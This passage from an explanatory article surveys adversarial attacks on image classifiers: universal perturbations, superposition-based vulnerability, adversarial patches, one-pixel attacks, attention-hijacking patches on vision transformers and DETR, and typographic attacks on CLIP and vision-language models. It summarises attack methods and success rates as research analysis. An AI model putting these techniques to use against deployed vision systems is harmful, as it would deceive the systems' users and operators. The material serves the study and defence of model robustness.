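Whether a feature is robust also depends on the kind of perturbation. In the toy problem, suppose the attacker can replace one coordinate with any value from −1 to +1 instead of shifting all of them slightly. Reversing the strong coordinate lowers its usefulness from 0.90 to −1, while changing one weak coordinate by 2 moves the average by only 0.0002. The sparse feature is now fragile and the dense feature is robust. A network trained to ignore faint patterns may therefore depend more on the few strong signals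 that a localized attack can alter.

### One pattern for most images

Most of the attacks so far compute a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is a single faint pattern that an attacker can add to many images to make a network misclassify them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2017 that such patterns can fool large image networks on most photographs.

Universal patterns are expected for a linear classifier, because adding the same pattern to any image shifts its score by the same amount. In the toy problem, adding 0.06 to every weak coordinate would make the classifier label almost all −1 inputs as +1, and would make +1 inputs look even more typical of their class. With ten equally common classes, a pattern that always produced the same label could fool an otherwise perfect classifier on up to 90% of images. A deep network's gradient changes from image to image,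 so a universal pattern must use a direction that keeps its effect across many images.

Jetley, Lord and Torr found patterns that mean nothing to people but that networks need for classifying ordinary images, and these same patterns can cause misclassification. Ilyas and colleagues cite this work and suggest that the patterns are non-robust features. One would expect a feature that is useful and easy to reverse to both help classification and cause errors.

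On this reading, a universal perturbation is spread across the pixels, and its faint changes may add up to the same strong feature inside the network whatever the photograph shows. It would then be more like a patch than it looks. But fooling many images with one pattern doesn't prove that a single feature is responsible. The pattern could contain several weak features that push different photographs over different boundaries.

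## Many faint features adding up inside the network

Just as the first layer of a network takes weighted sums of pixels, each later layer measures features by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's output. If the features overlap in that output, an attacker can raise the measured strength of one feature by faintly activating many others.

### More features than dimensions

Researchers who study the insides of networks often assume that a layer stores each feature as a direction. The output of a layer with 400 neurons is a point in 400 dimensions, and a feature that is active with strength $a_i$ moves that point a distance $a_i$ along its own direction $v_i$. With k features, the output is

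$$h = a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + \dots + a_kv_k$$

At most 400 directions in this space can be at right angles to one another. A layer can store more features than that only if some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn to do this when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. Overlapping features then seldom occur together, so the overlap does little harm. A negative bias followed by a ReLU can also filter out small errors.

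To read feature j, the next layer multiplies the output by that feature's direction:

$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's own activation, and the sum is interference. This sum has the same form as the sum over pixels in a linear classifier, with overlaps replacing weights and activations replacing pixel changes.

Random directions in 400 dimensions typically overlap by 1/√400, or 0.05. Suppose a layer stores a "toaster" feature and 1,000 others, half of which overlap with it by +0.05 and half by −0.05. The next layer responds only to toaster readings above 0.3. An ordinary photograph with no toaster activates ten of the other features at full strength. Their contributions to the toaster reading partly cancel, and the total is typically 0.05 × √10, or about 0.16. It exceeds 0.3 only if at least nine of the ten overlap positively, which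 has a chance of about 1%.

Now an attacker activates all 500 of the positively overlapping features at a strength of only 0.02. Each one adds 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 to the toaster reading, and together they add 0.5, well past the threshold. If the attacker had picked 500 of the features at random, the total would typically have been about 0.02.

How much the overlap helps the attacker depends on how one measures the size of the attack, just as it does with pixels. Suppose the attacker can raise or lower every feature. Under a limit on the largest single change, using all 1,001 features moves the toaster reading 1 + 1,000 × 0.05 = 51 times as far as changing the toaster feature alone. Under a limit on L2 length, the factor is only √(1 + 1,000 × 0.05²), or about 1.9. (In practice the attacker controls pixels, so neither limit applies exactly.)

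### The first test

Elhage and colleagues studied a network that compresses a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then tries to reconstruct the list. It uses one matrix of weights, W, for both steps:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. When every feature is always present, the network stores only as many features as it has dimensions and drops the rest. The weights from the inputs to the first reconstructed feature are (1, 0, 0, 0, …) without superposition and more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …) with it. Here ε is a small overlap, and an attacker can use all of the ε and −ε entries.

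The attack could change the input by up to 10% of the average input length. Following the gradient worked badly on very sparse data, because the ReLUs were off 99% of the time and gave zero gradient. Elhage and colleagues therefore calculated the best L2 attack on each feature and used the most harmful one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

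Even with unlimited training data, the best network of this kind for sparse features would use superposition and would still have the extra entries, so overfitting doesn't explain this result.

Elhage and colleagues also found that adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it completely required training against attacks 80% as large as the input. They were reluctant to say how much superposition matters for adversarial examples in practice, because good explanations that didn't involve it already existed.

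One objection concerns the measure of features per dimension. It is the sum of all the squared weights divided by the number of hidden dimensions:

$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{m}$$

If each stored feature has a direction of length about 1, the squared weights add up to roughly the number of stored features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, point out that multiplying the weights by a constant changes this measure arbitrarily. In many classifiers, doubling a layer's weights would quadruple the supposed number of features without changing any label.

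That is a good reason not to use the measure on ordinary classifiers. It is a much weaker objection to the original experiment, where the same matrix both stores and reads the features. Doubling W there would make the readings four times too large and the reconstruction wrong, so training fixes the scale of the weights.

### Does superposition cause the vulnerability?

Three years later, Gorton and Lewis (2025) repeated the test with 100 features in 20 dimensions in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity, from every feature always being present to each being present 10% of the time. Their main attack added a little noise to avoid the zero gradients, then took one gradient step, with the same 10% limit.

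Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip. The ReLU may cause it, because activating one feature in a pair pushes the other's reading below zero, and the ReLU then sets that reading to zero.

Researchers vary superposition indirectly in this kind of experiment, by changing the sparsity of the data, so any other effect of sparsity could be mistaken for an effect of superposition. Elhage and colleagues warn, about another of their toy models, that losses at different sparsities are not comparable because the tasks differ.

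Gorton and Lewis reply that sparsity by itself should make a network look more robust, since fewer ReLUs are on and less of the attack gets through. They also trained a second set of networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks had fewer features per dimension and were harder to fool than the ordinary networks. In the examples they plotted, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary networks as in the robust ones.

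This removes the confounding with sparsity, but adversarial training is meant to reduce vulnerability and could also do so in ways other than lowering superposition. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others, even with the same number of features per dimension.

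### Indirect evidence from ResNet18

Nobody knows the true features in a real image network, so nobody can count them or measure how much they overlap. Gorton and Lewis instead used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and is trained to rebuild a layer's output from only a few of them at a time.

They used versions of ResNet18, a common image network, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks with L2 limits of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of its four main stages, allowing 8, 16 or 32 active directions per reconstruction. With the same number of active directions, reconstruction error was consistently lower for the more robust networks.

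Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition makes the autoencoder's task harder. With more features in the same space, it has more directions to learn, more of them are active at once, and those that lie close together are easy to confuse. A lower error would then indicate less superposition, and they say they can't think of another change that would lower it.

Robust training might make a layer's output vary in fewer directions, for example by discarding fine detail. The output would then be easier to rebuild from a few directions whether or not the remaining features overlapped. They might even overlap more, since they would have less room. Reconstruction error measures how compressible a layer's output is, which depends on more than superposition. Since nobody can change superposition in ResNet18 directly, the experiment can show that robust training affects this error, but not that lower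 superposition makes a network robust.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce the number of features. They also train sparse autoencoders, but they measure each direction's share of the total activation, $p_i$, and calculate an effective number of features:

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

F is 100 if 100 directions share the activation equally, and close to 1 if one direction accounts for almost all of it. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition. In toy networks with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true level of superposition.

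The experiments used networks of various sizes, trained on PGD examples made from handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. The number of effective features rose in two-class tasks, at most doubling, but tended to fall in ten-class tasks, by up to 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features while the deeper ones gained many.

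So robustness does not require fewer features, contrary to what a simple version of the superposition account would predict. A weaker version could still be true, because F counts features without measuring how they overlap. A wide network could add features but arrange them so that an attacker gains less from their overlaps. Neither group measured the overlaps in a real network.

### A task with a known right answer

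In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) designed a classification task in which they could measure every overlap. The input contains several pieces of evidence for each of k classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input to m dimensions, fewer than k, before it scores the classes. Because the correct class depends only on these totals, they can recalculate it after an attack. They count an attack as successful only if the network's answer changes and the correct one doesn't, a condition that tests on photographs leave out.

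One of their examples, with class names added, shows how interference leads to a mistake. Suppose a network has two dimensions for three classes. The direction for "cat" is (1, 0), for "dog" (0, 1) and for "truck" (0.71, −0.71). The truck direction overlaps with both of the others, so evidence for a truck raises the cat score and lowers the dog score:

$$\text{cat score} = \text{cat} + 0.71\,\text{truck}, \qquad \text{dog score} = \text{dog} - 0.71\,\text{truck}$$

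An input with 0.5 of cat evidence, 0.6 of dog evidence and no truck evidence gets the right label, "dog". Adding 0.1 of truck evidence changes the scores to 0.571 for "cat" and 0.529 for "dog". The network now outputs "cat", although the input still has more dog evidence than any other kind. If the truck direction were (0.71, 0.71) instead, truck evidence would raise both scores equally and this attack would fail. Both cases have the same number of features per dimension, so whether the attack works also depends on how the feature directions are arranged.

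For an attack from class s to class t, Stevinson and colleagues prove that the best L2 perturbation is proportional to

$$W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

where $W_e$ is the matrix that maps the input into the bottleneck, and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. They compared this prediction with the perturbations that PGD found, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in ten and 0.92 for 90 in 30. Random directions scored about zero. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the output hardly changed the results for the two larger sizes.

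This close match is weaker evidence than it looks because the network is linear. The predicted perturbation is the input gradient of the gap between the two scores, and PGD follows the gradient, so the two should agree in any linear network. An independent team that repeated the toy experiments in 2026 got a similarity of 1.00 at all three sizes by letting PGD continue after its first success. The match persisted even when the bottleneck had a dimension for every class, although the attacks failed to produce a mistake in that case.

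The better evidence comes from changing the amount of superposition. Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts when networks had as many dimensions as classes. The table shows the percentage of inputs that networks classified correctly under attack as the number of classes per dimension rose.

| Classes per dimension | Stevinson and colleagues, 2 dimensions | Replication, 2 dimensions | Stevinson and colleagues, 5 dimensions | Replication, 5 dimensions |
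|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

The replication found the same decline, though some figures differ a lot. The replicators trained their networks four times as long, which they think made the two-dimensional ones more robust. They also found that the published code left out the random starting points and repeated attempts that the paper describes. Adding them made the attack stronger.

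Crowding does create vulnerability in this task. In the table, ten classes in five dimensions were far more robust than eight classes in two dimensions, at 87.2% against 11.1%, or 70.5% against 18.7% in the replication. Adding classes could make the task harder to defend regardless of superposition, because the two largest totals tend to be closer when more classes compete, but that effect alone would have made the ten-class case less robust.

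In another test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to be at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the evidence for that class. The interference sum predicts this, since a feature with no overlap contributes nothing.

### Why the same attack works on different networks

The best perturbation depends only on how the feature directions are arranged relative to one another. Rotating all the directions together doesn't change it, so two networks with the same arrangement have the same best attacks even if none of their neurons match.

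Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which features occurred together in the training data. When features occurred independently, networks with different random starting weights arranged them differently, and an attack made for one network fooled another 5% of the time. When features occurred in pairs, 33% of attacks transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to be active together, nearly all the networks learned the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

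The replication found the same trend, with different percentages. It also found that paired features don't always move to right angles, as Stevinson and colleagues reported. In a tight bottleneck, the two directions tended to merge instead. Elhage and colleagues had seen something similar in their toy networks, where two features that always occurred together could collapse into one.

Gorton and Lewis think overlapping features could also explain why networks trained on the mislabelled images of Ilyas and colleagues learned to recognise real photographs. They suggest that the perturbations contain combinations of features that are useful in their own right. They didn't test this idea, and it is incomplete, because features that merely overlap with "cat" inside one network wouldn't teach another network what cats look like. The best attack on a feature also includes a little of the feature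 itself, the 1 in (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), and this may be what the second network learns from.

### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in photographs using vision transformers, which cut an image into small patches and repeatedly combine information across them. They inserted a bottleneck just before the class scores. The last layer's weights then give one direction per class, so the overlaps between classes are easy to measure.

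An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". The overlaps between the class directions predict such side effects. For each attack, Stevinson and colleagues compared these predictions with the effects of the pixel changes, which they estimated from the gradients. They left out the original and target classes, whose scores have to change for the attack to succeed. On CIFAR-10, the correlation averaged 0.89 when the ten classes shared two dimensions and fell to 0.16 with ten dimensions. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

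A bottleneck can also form during training. In transformers with 384 dimensions and no inserted bottleneck, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 cut the number of directions that held 95% of the variation from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay is a routine part of training, so ordinary networks may have more interference than their width suggests.

These results show that overlaps shape the side effects of an attack, but not that they make the attack possible. For the network to classify a truck as a car, the car score only has to exceed the others, so the change in the horse score could be incidental. Widening the bottleneck also hardly helped, which suggests that interference in the last layer isn't the main cause of the vulnerability. With PGD limited to 2/255, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, even though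 the average overlap between classes was about five times smaller with ten. The wider network was also much more accurate on unaltered images, so it lost a slightly larger share of its accuracy to the attack.

Stevinson and colleagues use the same figures to argue that low capacity alone doesn't explain the vulnerability. Accuracy on blurred and noisy images, by contrast, rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the bottleneck widened. Their argument seems sound, but the figures also suggest that most of the vulnerability in these networks doesn't come from overlaps between class directions. It could still come from superposition in earlier layers, which the study didn't measure.

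### Vulnerability without superposition

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but they explicitly do not claim that it is necessary. A linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell 3s from 7s had no hidden layer in which to store overlapping features, yet it was very easy to fool.

The classifier's weights add up small changes across 784 pixels without storing the pixels in superposition. As Stevinson and colleagues define it, superposition requires that a decoder can approximately recover each feature's activation from the compressed representation. No decoder could recover 784 pixel values from the classifier's single score, because the classifier discards most of the information in the image.

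A linear classifier is vulnerable only if its weights differ from the true rule. Superposition is one reason a network's weights might differ from it, along with overfitting and faint patterns that do predict the label.

### From one layer to the next

In the superposition account, unlike the sum over pixels, small changes can add up more than once in a deep network. Faint pixel changes add up to faint changes in the first layer's features, which add up through their overlaps to changes in the second layer's features, and so on. Gorton and Lewis argue that errors grow this way as they pass through the network.

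The growth could be large even if each layer contributes little. In the example with the toaster feature, the best attack moved the reading 1.9 times as far as changing that feature alone. If five layers in a row each had that effect, the effects would multiply to a factor of about 23. This estimate is optimistic for the attacker, because a single set of pixel changes has to work for all the layers. The change that does most in one layer may not produce the best change for the next, and ReLUs can remove small errors between layers.

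Gorton and Lewis counted how many dictionary directions were active in ResNet18 for 100,000 ordinary images and for attacked ones. PGD increased the average from 36 to 40 after the first layer, from 73 to 101 after the third stage and from 126 to 351 after the fourth. These increases are consistent with interference building up with depth. However, FGSM raised the average after the fourth stage only from 126 to 128. Attacked images also differ from those that sparse autoencoders are normally trained on, so some of the extra directions may reflect a poor fit.

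If the counts are roughly right, a PGD perturbation is spread across thousands of pixels in the input and hundreds of features deep inside the network. But the counts don't measure how strongly each feature is active. One of the 351 could cause most of the change in the network's output, while the others are side effects of activating it.

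## Patches and few-pixel changes

Brown and colleagues optimise a patch's average effect over many photographs, positions, sizes and angles. In symbols, they look for the patch p that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\,\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

Here ŷ is the class the attacker wants. The operation A rotates and scales the patch according to t, then pastes it into the photograph x at location l. Each optimisation step picks a photograph, location, angle and size at random, then moves the patch's pixels along the gradient. A detail that helps on one background but hurts on others doesn't help on average, so the finished patch works on most backgrounds.

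A patch's success depends heavily on its size. According to the summary of Brown and colleagues' results in *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018), an attacker with access to the network needs a patch covering about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of tests. In a 224 × 224 image, that is a square about 71 pixels wide. A patch disguised as something innocent needs to cover about 35%, because the disguise limits which patterns the optimisation can use. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) retested the original method with "toaster" patches covering 14% of the image, which succeeded 97.9% to 100% of the time on four networks.

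Patches also transfer to networks the attacker has not seen, but less reliably. Brown and colleagues tried a printed patch on an object-recognition phone app, and it had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

### Two per cent of the image

Karmon and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with much smaller patches, squares of 42 × 42 pixels that took up about 2% of a 299 × 299 photograph. They placed the patches near a corner so that they would not cover the main object.

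The first patches were each optimised for a single photograph and position, with pixel values allowed to go beyond what a screen can display. The network chose the target class in 91% of trials, and in 79% it did so with at least 90% confidence. But moving a patch by one pixel restored the original label, again with high confidence. A patch also failed on another photograph unless a border of the surrounding pixels was moved with it.

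A patch like this behaves more like a faint perturbation than the single strong signal it appears to be, because its many contributions have to line up with a particular image. Karmon and colleagues removed this dependence by varying the photograph and position during the optimisation, as Brown and colleagues had. Karmon's group made patches for 14 target classes and pasted them into the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs.

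| Allowed pixel values | Network chose the target class | Target class with at least 90% confidence | Network gave up the original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 89% | 43% | 100% |
| Displayable values only | 74.1% | 28.3% | 78.9% |

Success rates varied widely between classes. With displayable values, a "baseball" patch succeeded in 98% of tests on bananas, while a "volcano" patch succeeded in 6%. Photographs of academic gowns resisted nearly every patch. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small patch can imitate a class with a distinctive local pattern, such as the stitching on a baseball, more easily than a class with a large overall shape.

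### From every pixel to one

The extreme case is a change to a single pixel. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, searched for such changes using only the network's output probabilities. Their method starts with hundreds of random guesses at the pixel's position and colour, combines them to make new guesses, and keeps the ones that work better.

| Images | Networks | Images misclassified after a one-pixel change |
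|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | Three convolutional networks | 63.5% to 72.9% |
| CIFAR-10, original version | The same three designs | 22.6% to 35.2% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 16.0% |

The first row, which people often quote, overstates the weakness. The Kaggle version, from a public competition, includes images altered by blurring, rotation or bad pixels, and Su and colleagues did not exclude images that the networks already misclassified. On the original test set, they attacked only correctly classified images, and the attack failed on roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of them. It also failed on about 84% of the ImageNet photographs, although that test used only 150 images.

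These figures could be too low, because a failed search doesn't prove that no pixel would have worked. The ImageNet images had about 50 times as many pixels as the CIFAR-10 ones, but Su and colleagues used the same search size for both.

Allowing a few more pixels makes a big difference. On the Kaggle images, changing three pixels instead of one raised the success rate against one network from 68.7% to 86.5%. Su and colleagues also compare their results on the original images with those of two other attacks:

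| Attack | Pixels changed, out of 1,024 | Success on Network in Network | Success on VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | 1 | 35.2% | 31.4% |
| Narodytska and colleagues | About 30 | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| FGSM | 1,024 | 93.7% | 90.9% |

The figures come from papers with different settings, so the small gap between the last two rows doesn't mean much. But changing about 3% of the pixels seems roughly as effective as changing all of them.

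The fewer pixels an attack uses, the more it has to change each one. The successful one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 moved each colour value by an average of 123 to 145 steps out of 255. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) describes a five-pixel attack whose average change was only 19.39 steps. In total, the single pixel accounts for about 370 to 435 steps and the five pixels for about 290. Changing every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps adds up to 24,576. By L1 size, then, the few-pixel attacks are less than 2% as large as the customary faint one. (An attacker with an L1 limit does best by concentrating the change, as in a linear classifier.)

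Su and colleagues argue that accumulated tiny changes might not be needed to explain why networks are so sensitive. They have a point, because a one-pixel change isn't a sum over thousands of pixels. The networks' average confidence in their wrong answers was 54% to 60% on the original CIFAR-10 images, so not all of these images were just barely over the boundary. But the one-pixel results don't replace accumulation as an explanation, because an attack that changes every pixel fools these networks on more than 90% of images. For most of those images, the search found no single-pixel change that works.

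*Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) describes the one-pixel attack as a "totally different scenario", in which a network vulnerable to the usual attacks may be resistant, and vice versa.

A one-pixel attack is as concentrated as possible in the input, but its effect spreads in the first layer of the network. In one of the networks that Su and colleagues attacked, this layer slides 96 filters of 3 × 3 pixels across the image. A pixel that isn't near the edge falls under each filter in nine positions, so changing it can alter 864 numbers in that layer. In another of the networks, with 192 filters of 5 × 5 pixels, it can alter 4,800. The next layer adds these numbers up with its own weights, so the attack's effect there is a sum of many contributions.

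### Adding up a patch

A 50 × 50 colour patch alters 7,500 coordinates, about 5% of those in a 224 × 224 image. If the image is mid-grey and the patch sets every coordinate it covers to 0 or 1, each one changes by 0.5 and the total change is 3,750. That is less than the total of about 4,720 from changing every coordinate of the image by 8/255, even though the patch is conspicuous.

The last column of the table shows the effect of each change on the linear classifier with random weights from the earlier example, if every coordinate moves in the direction that helps the attack.

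| Change to a 224 × 224 colour image | Coordinates changed | Change in each | Total change (L1) | Euclidean length (L2) | Shift in the linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, faint | 150,528 | 8/255 | 4,720 | 12 | 9.7 |
| 50 × 50 patch | 7,500 | 0.5 | 3,750 | 43 | 7.7 |
| 16 × 16 patch | 768 | 0.5 | 384 | 14 | 0.8 |
| One pixel | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.003 |

The 50 × 50 patch moves the score nearly as far as the faint change does. Although the patch occupies a single region of the image, its effect is also a sum of many small contributions, coordinated to push the score in the same direction. The average coordinate contributes only about 0.001. If the patch's pixels were set to black or white at random, the contributions would mostly cancel, and this classifier's score would typically shift by only about 0.11, some 70 times less.

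Even the 16 × 16 patch can outweigh the photograph's own contribution of about 0.5, but a single pixel's effect is far too small. One pixel's average effect is about seven times larger on a CIFAR-10 image than on the photograph, because each coordinate has a larger share of the weights, but it is still only 0.02. The linear calculation is therefore consistent with the finding that most images resist a one-pixel change. It can explain the exceptions only if those images lie very near the boundary or the trained network is far more sensitive to some pixels than a network with random weights would be.

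### How a small region comes to dominate

In a real network, one region can outweigh the rest in more ways than in a linear classifier. The last layers of a convolutional network such as ResNet-50 produce a 7 × 7 grid for a 224 × 224 photograph, with a value for every feature at each of the 49 positions. A pooling step then reduces each feature's 49 values to one, in this case by averaging them.

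Suppose a banana raises a "banana" feature to 4 at 20 of the 49 positions, for an average of 80/49, or about 1.6. A sticker that affects only four positions can match this by raising a "toaster" feature to 20 at each of them. ReLU has no upper limit, so nothing in the network rules out such a value, even if ordinary photographs never produce one. If the network pools by taking the maximum instead, a single position with a value above 4 is enough.

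There is little direct evidence that patches work this way. Karmon and colleagues found that patches succeeded more often when their pixels could take any value, which makes sense if signal strength matters, but they didn't measure the activations inside the network.

Researchers have looked more closely at vision transformers, which turn each small square of the image, often 16 × 16 pixels, into a list of numbers called a token. In an attention layer, every token produces three further lists: a query, a key and a value. The weight that token j gives to token i depends on how well j's query matches i's key:

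$$a_{ji} = \frac{e^{\,q_j\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}}{\sum_r e^{\,q_j\cdot k_r/\sqrt d}}$$

d is the length of the queries and keys. The layer then gives token j an average of all the values, using these weights. The weights always add up to 1, so a token that gets more weight leaves less for the others. A 224 × 224 image has 196 tokens. If one of them has a score of 10 for a query (after dividing by √d) and the rest have scores of 0, it gets 99% of the weight.

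*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) shows how a patch can exploit this. In trained transformers, the queries often form one cluster and the keys another. If a patch moves its own token's key towards the query cluster, that key can become the best match for most of the image's queries.

This takeover also comes from many small changes adding up, because the match between a query and a key is a weighted sum over many dimensions. Lovisotto and colleagues simulated an attention layer in which the attacker could alter one token. They measured how much each of the token's numbers had to change before at least 95% of the queries gave it at least 99% of their attention. The required change shrank as the number of dimensions grew, as it does in a linear classifier whose average weight stays the same. It also shrank when the weights were larger and when the average of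 the inputs was farther from zero. Softmax then turns a moderately higher score into nearly all of the attention.

An ordinary gradient attack makes little use of this opportunity. In the transformers tested, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore added a term to the attack that directly rewards a better match between the queries and the patch's key.

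They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a 16 × 16 pixel patch in the top left corner. The patch covers exactly one token, or 0.5% of a 224 × 224 image and 0.17% of a 384 × 384 one. The table shows the percentage of photographs each network classified correctly. ViT and DeiT are two families of vision transformer, each in a tiny (T) and a base (B) size.

| Network | No patch | Patch from a standard attack | Patch that also targets attention |
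|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 80.6% | 49.0% | not applicable |
| ViT-T | 73.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 × 384 images | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384 × 384 images | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

Attacking one token out of 196 can defeat some of these transformers almost completely. But the standard attack already causes most of the damage, so the table doesn't establish that captured attention is the main cause, though the standard attack may also capture some attention. The comparison with ResNet50 also depends on where the patch is placed. Lovisotto and colleagues note that a patch in the centre might harm a convolutional network more than one in a corner.

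The evidence is stronger for DETR, an object detector that feeds the output of a convolutional network into a transformer to find and label every object in a scene. Lovisotto and colleagues optimised patches covering less than 0.64% of the image to make DETR miss objects. They measured its performance with mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors, and ignored any detection that mostly overlapped the patch, so the score reflects the patch's effect on the rest of the image.

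For the version of DETR where the effect was greatest, the score was 54.4 without a patch and 31.8 with a standard patch. It fell to 2.05 when the attack targeted only the attention in the first transformer layer, with no direct reward for wrong outputs, so capturing attention was enough to make this detector fail. Another version scored 53.0 without a patch, 34.9 with a standard patch and 29.5 under the same attention attack, so some detectors are more vulnerable than others. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that large activations from the convolutional part make the first transformer layer especially brittle.

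Brown and colleagues had predicted that a toaster patch would make a detector find a toaster where the patch is, without affecting its detection of other objects. That could still be right for ordinary toaster patches, since the DETR patches were made to hide other objects rather than to look like a toaster to the network. But when a detector processes the whole scene jointly, a small patch can affect the detection of distant objects.

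### Stickers as exaggerated features

Brown and colleagues attribute the success of patches to the design of the classification task. A photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so a network has to learn which object is the most salient. A patch can therefore determine the predicted label by being far more salient to the network than the real objects.

Their control experiment supports this. They pasted a photograph of a real toaster into the test images in place of the patch, at various sizes, and it fooled the networks much less often. The photograph showed the target class and covered the same area, so the patch must contain stronger evidence for the toaster class than a normal toaster does. Many of the patches that Karmon and colleagues made contain recognisable parts of the target class, such as fur or eyes, and look a little like miniature versions of it.

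Karmon and colleagues nevertheless doubt the explanation. They took patched photographs and used the gradient to adjust the whole image until the network returned to the original label, then looked at which pixels had changed. If the patch caused the network's mistake, they reasoned, most of the correction should fall inside it. In some cases much of the correction did, but a lot also fell on the original object, and in other cases almost none of it fell on the patch.

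This test can't settle the matter, because a gradient measures what would change the score now, not what produced it. In a linear classifier, the gradient is the same list of weights with or without a patch, so the correction would be spread over the whole image even if the patch had caused the entire error. It may be easier to restore the label "whale" by strengthening the evidence for a whale than by weakening the evidence for a baseball.

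With written labels, it is much clearer which feature an attack uses. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied the image-and-text model CLIP and found neurons that respond to a concept whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. One neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that activating this neuron with dollar signs made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. A handwritten note can be enough to cause such errors, so these attacks need no gradients or access to the model.

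Goh and colleagues printed a word at the same eight places in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as successful if CLIP changed its prediction to the target class.

| Target class | Text added | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 6.99% | 36.4% |

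Goh and colleagues' best attacks reached 97% with about 7% of the pixels changed. They selected these cases by looking for words to which the neurons seemed sensitive and searching the list of class names for short ones that worked. Still, a plain, unoptimised word can do about as well as an optimised patch of similar size does on other networks.

It is also the best evidence so far that a visible change can act through a few strong features. In a separate test, Goh and colleagues trained a classifier on CLIP's neurons that used an average of only three neurons per class. The correct class was among its top five guesses for 56.4% of ImageNet photographs, which is poor by modern standards but very good for so few neurons. They also artificially increased the activation of individual neurons while CLIP processed a blank image, and the score for the matching emotion word went up. This shows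 that one strongly active neuron can change the output by itself. It doesn't prove that writing "trash" on a photograph works through a single neuron, because the word may activate many others too.

*Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) describes the effect as a shift in CLIP's overall summary of the image toward the meaning of the added text, sometimes far enough to change the label. The problem extends to other vision-language models, which process images and text together. *SCAM* (2025) is a large collection of real photographs, each showing an object with an unrelated handwritten word. For example, the word "taxi" can make a model classify a clock as a taxi. In the version published the following year, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) list SigLIP and CLIP among the models that researchers have found to be vulnerable. In these attacks the model responds to the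 meaning of text that people can read, whereas an optimised patch need not look like anything a person would recognise.

A faint perturbation can also override a visible word. In *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort put stickers with the name of the correct class on CIFAR-10 images, which raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%. He then computed small perturbations for the images with their stickers. In one case, the perturbation changed CLIP's answer from "frog" to a confident "automobile", even though the sticker read "FROG".

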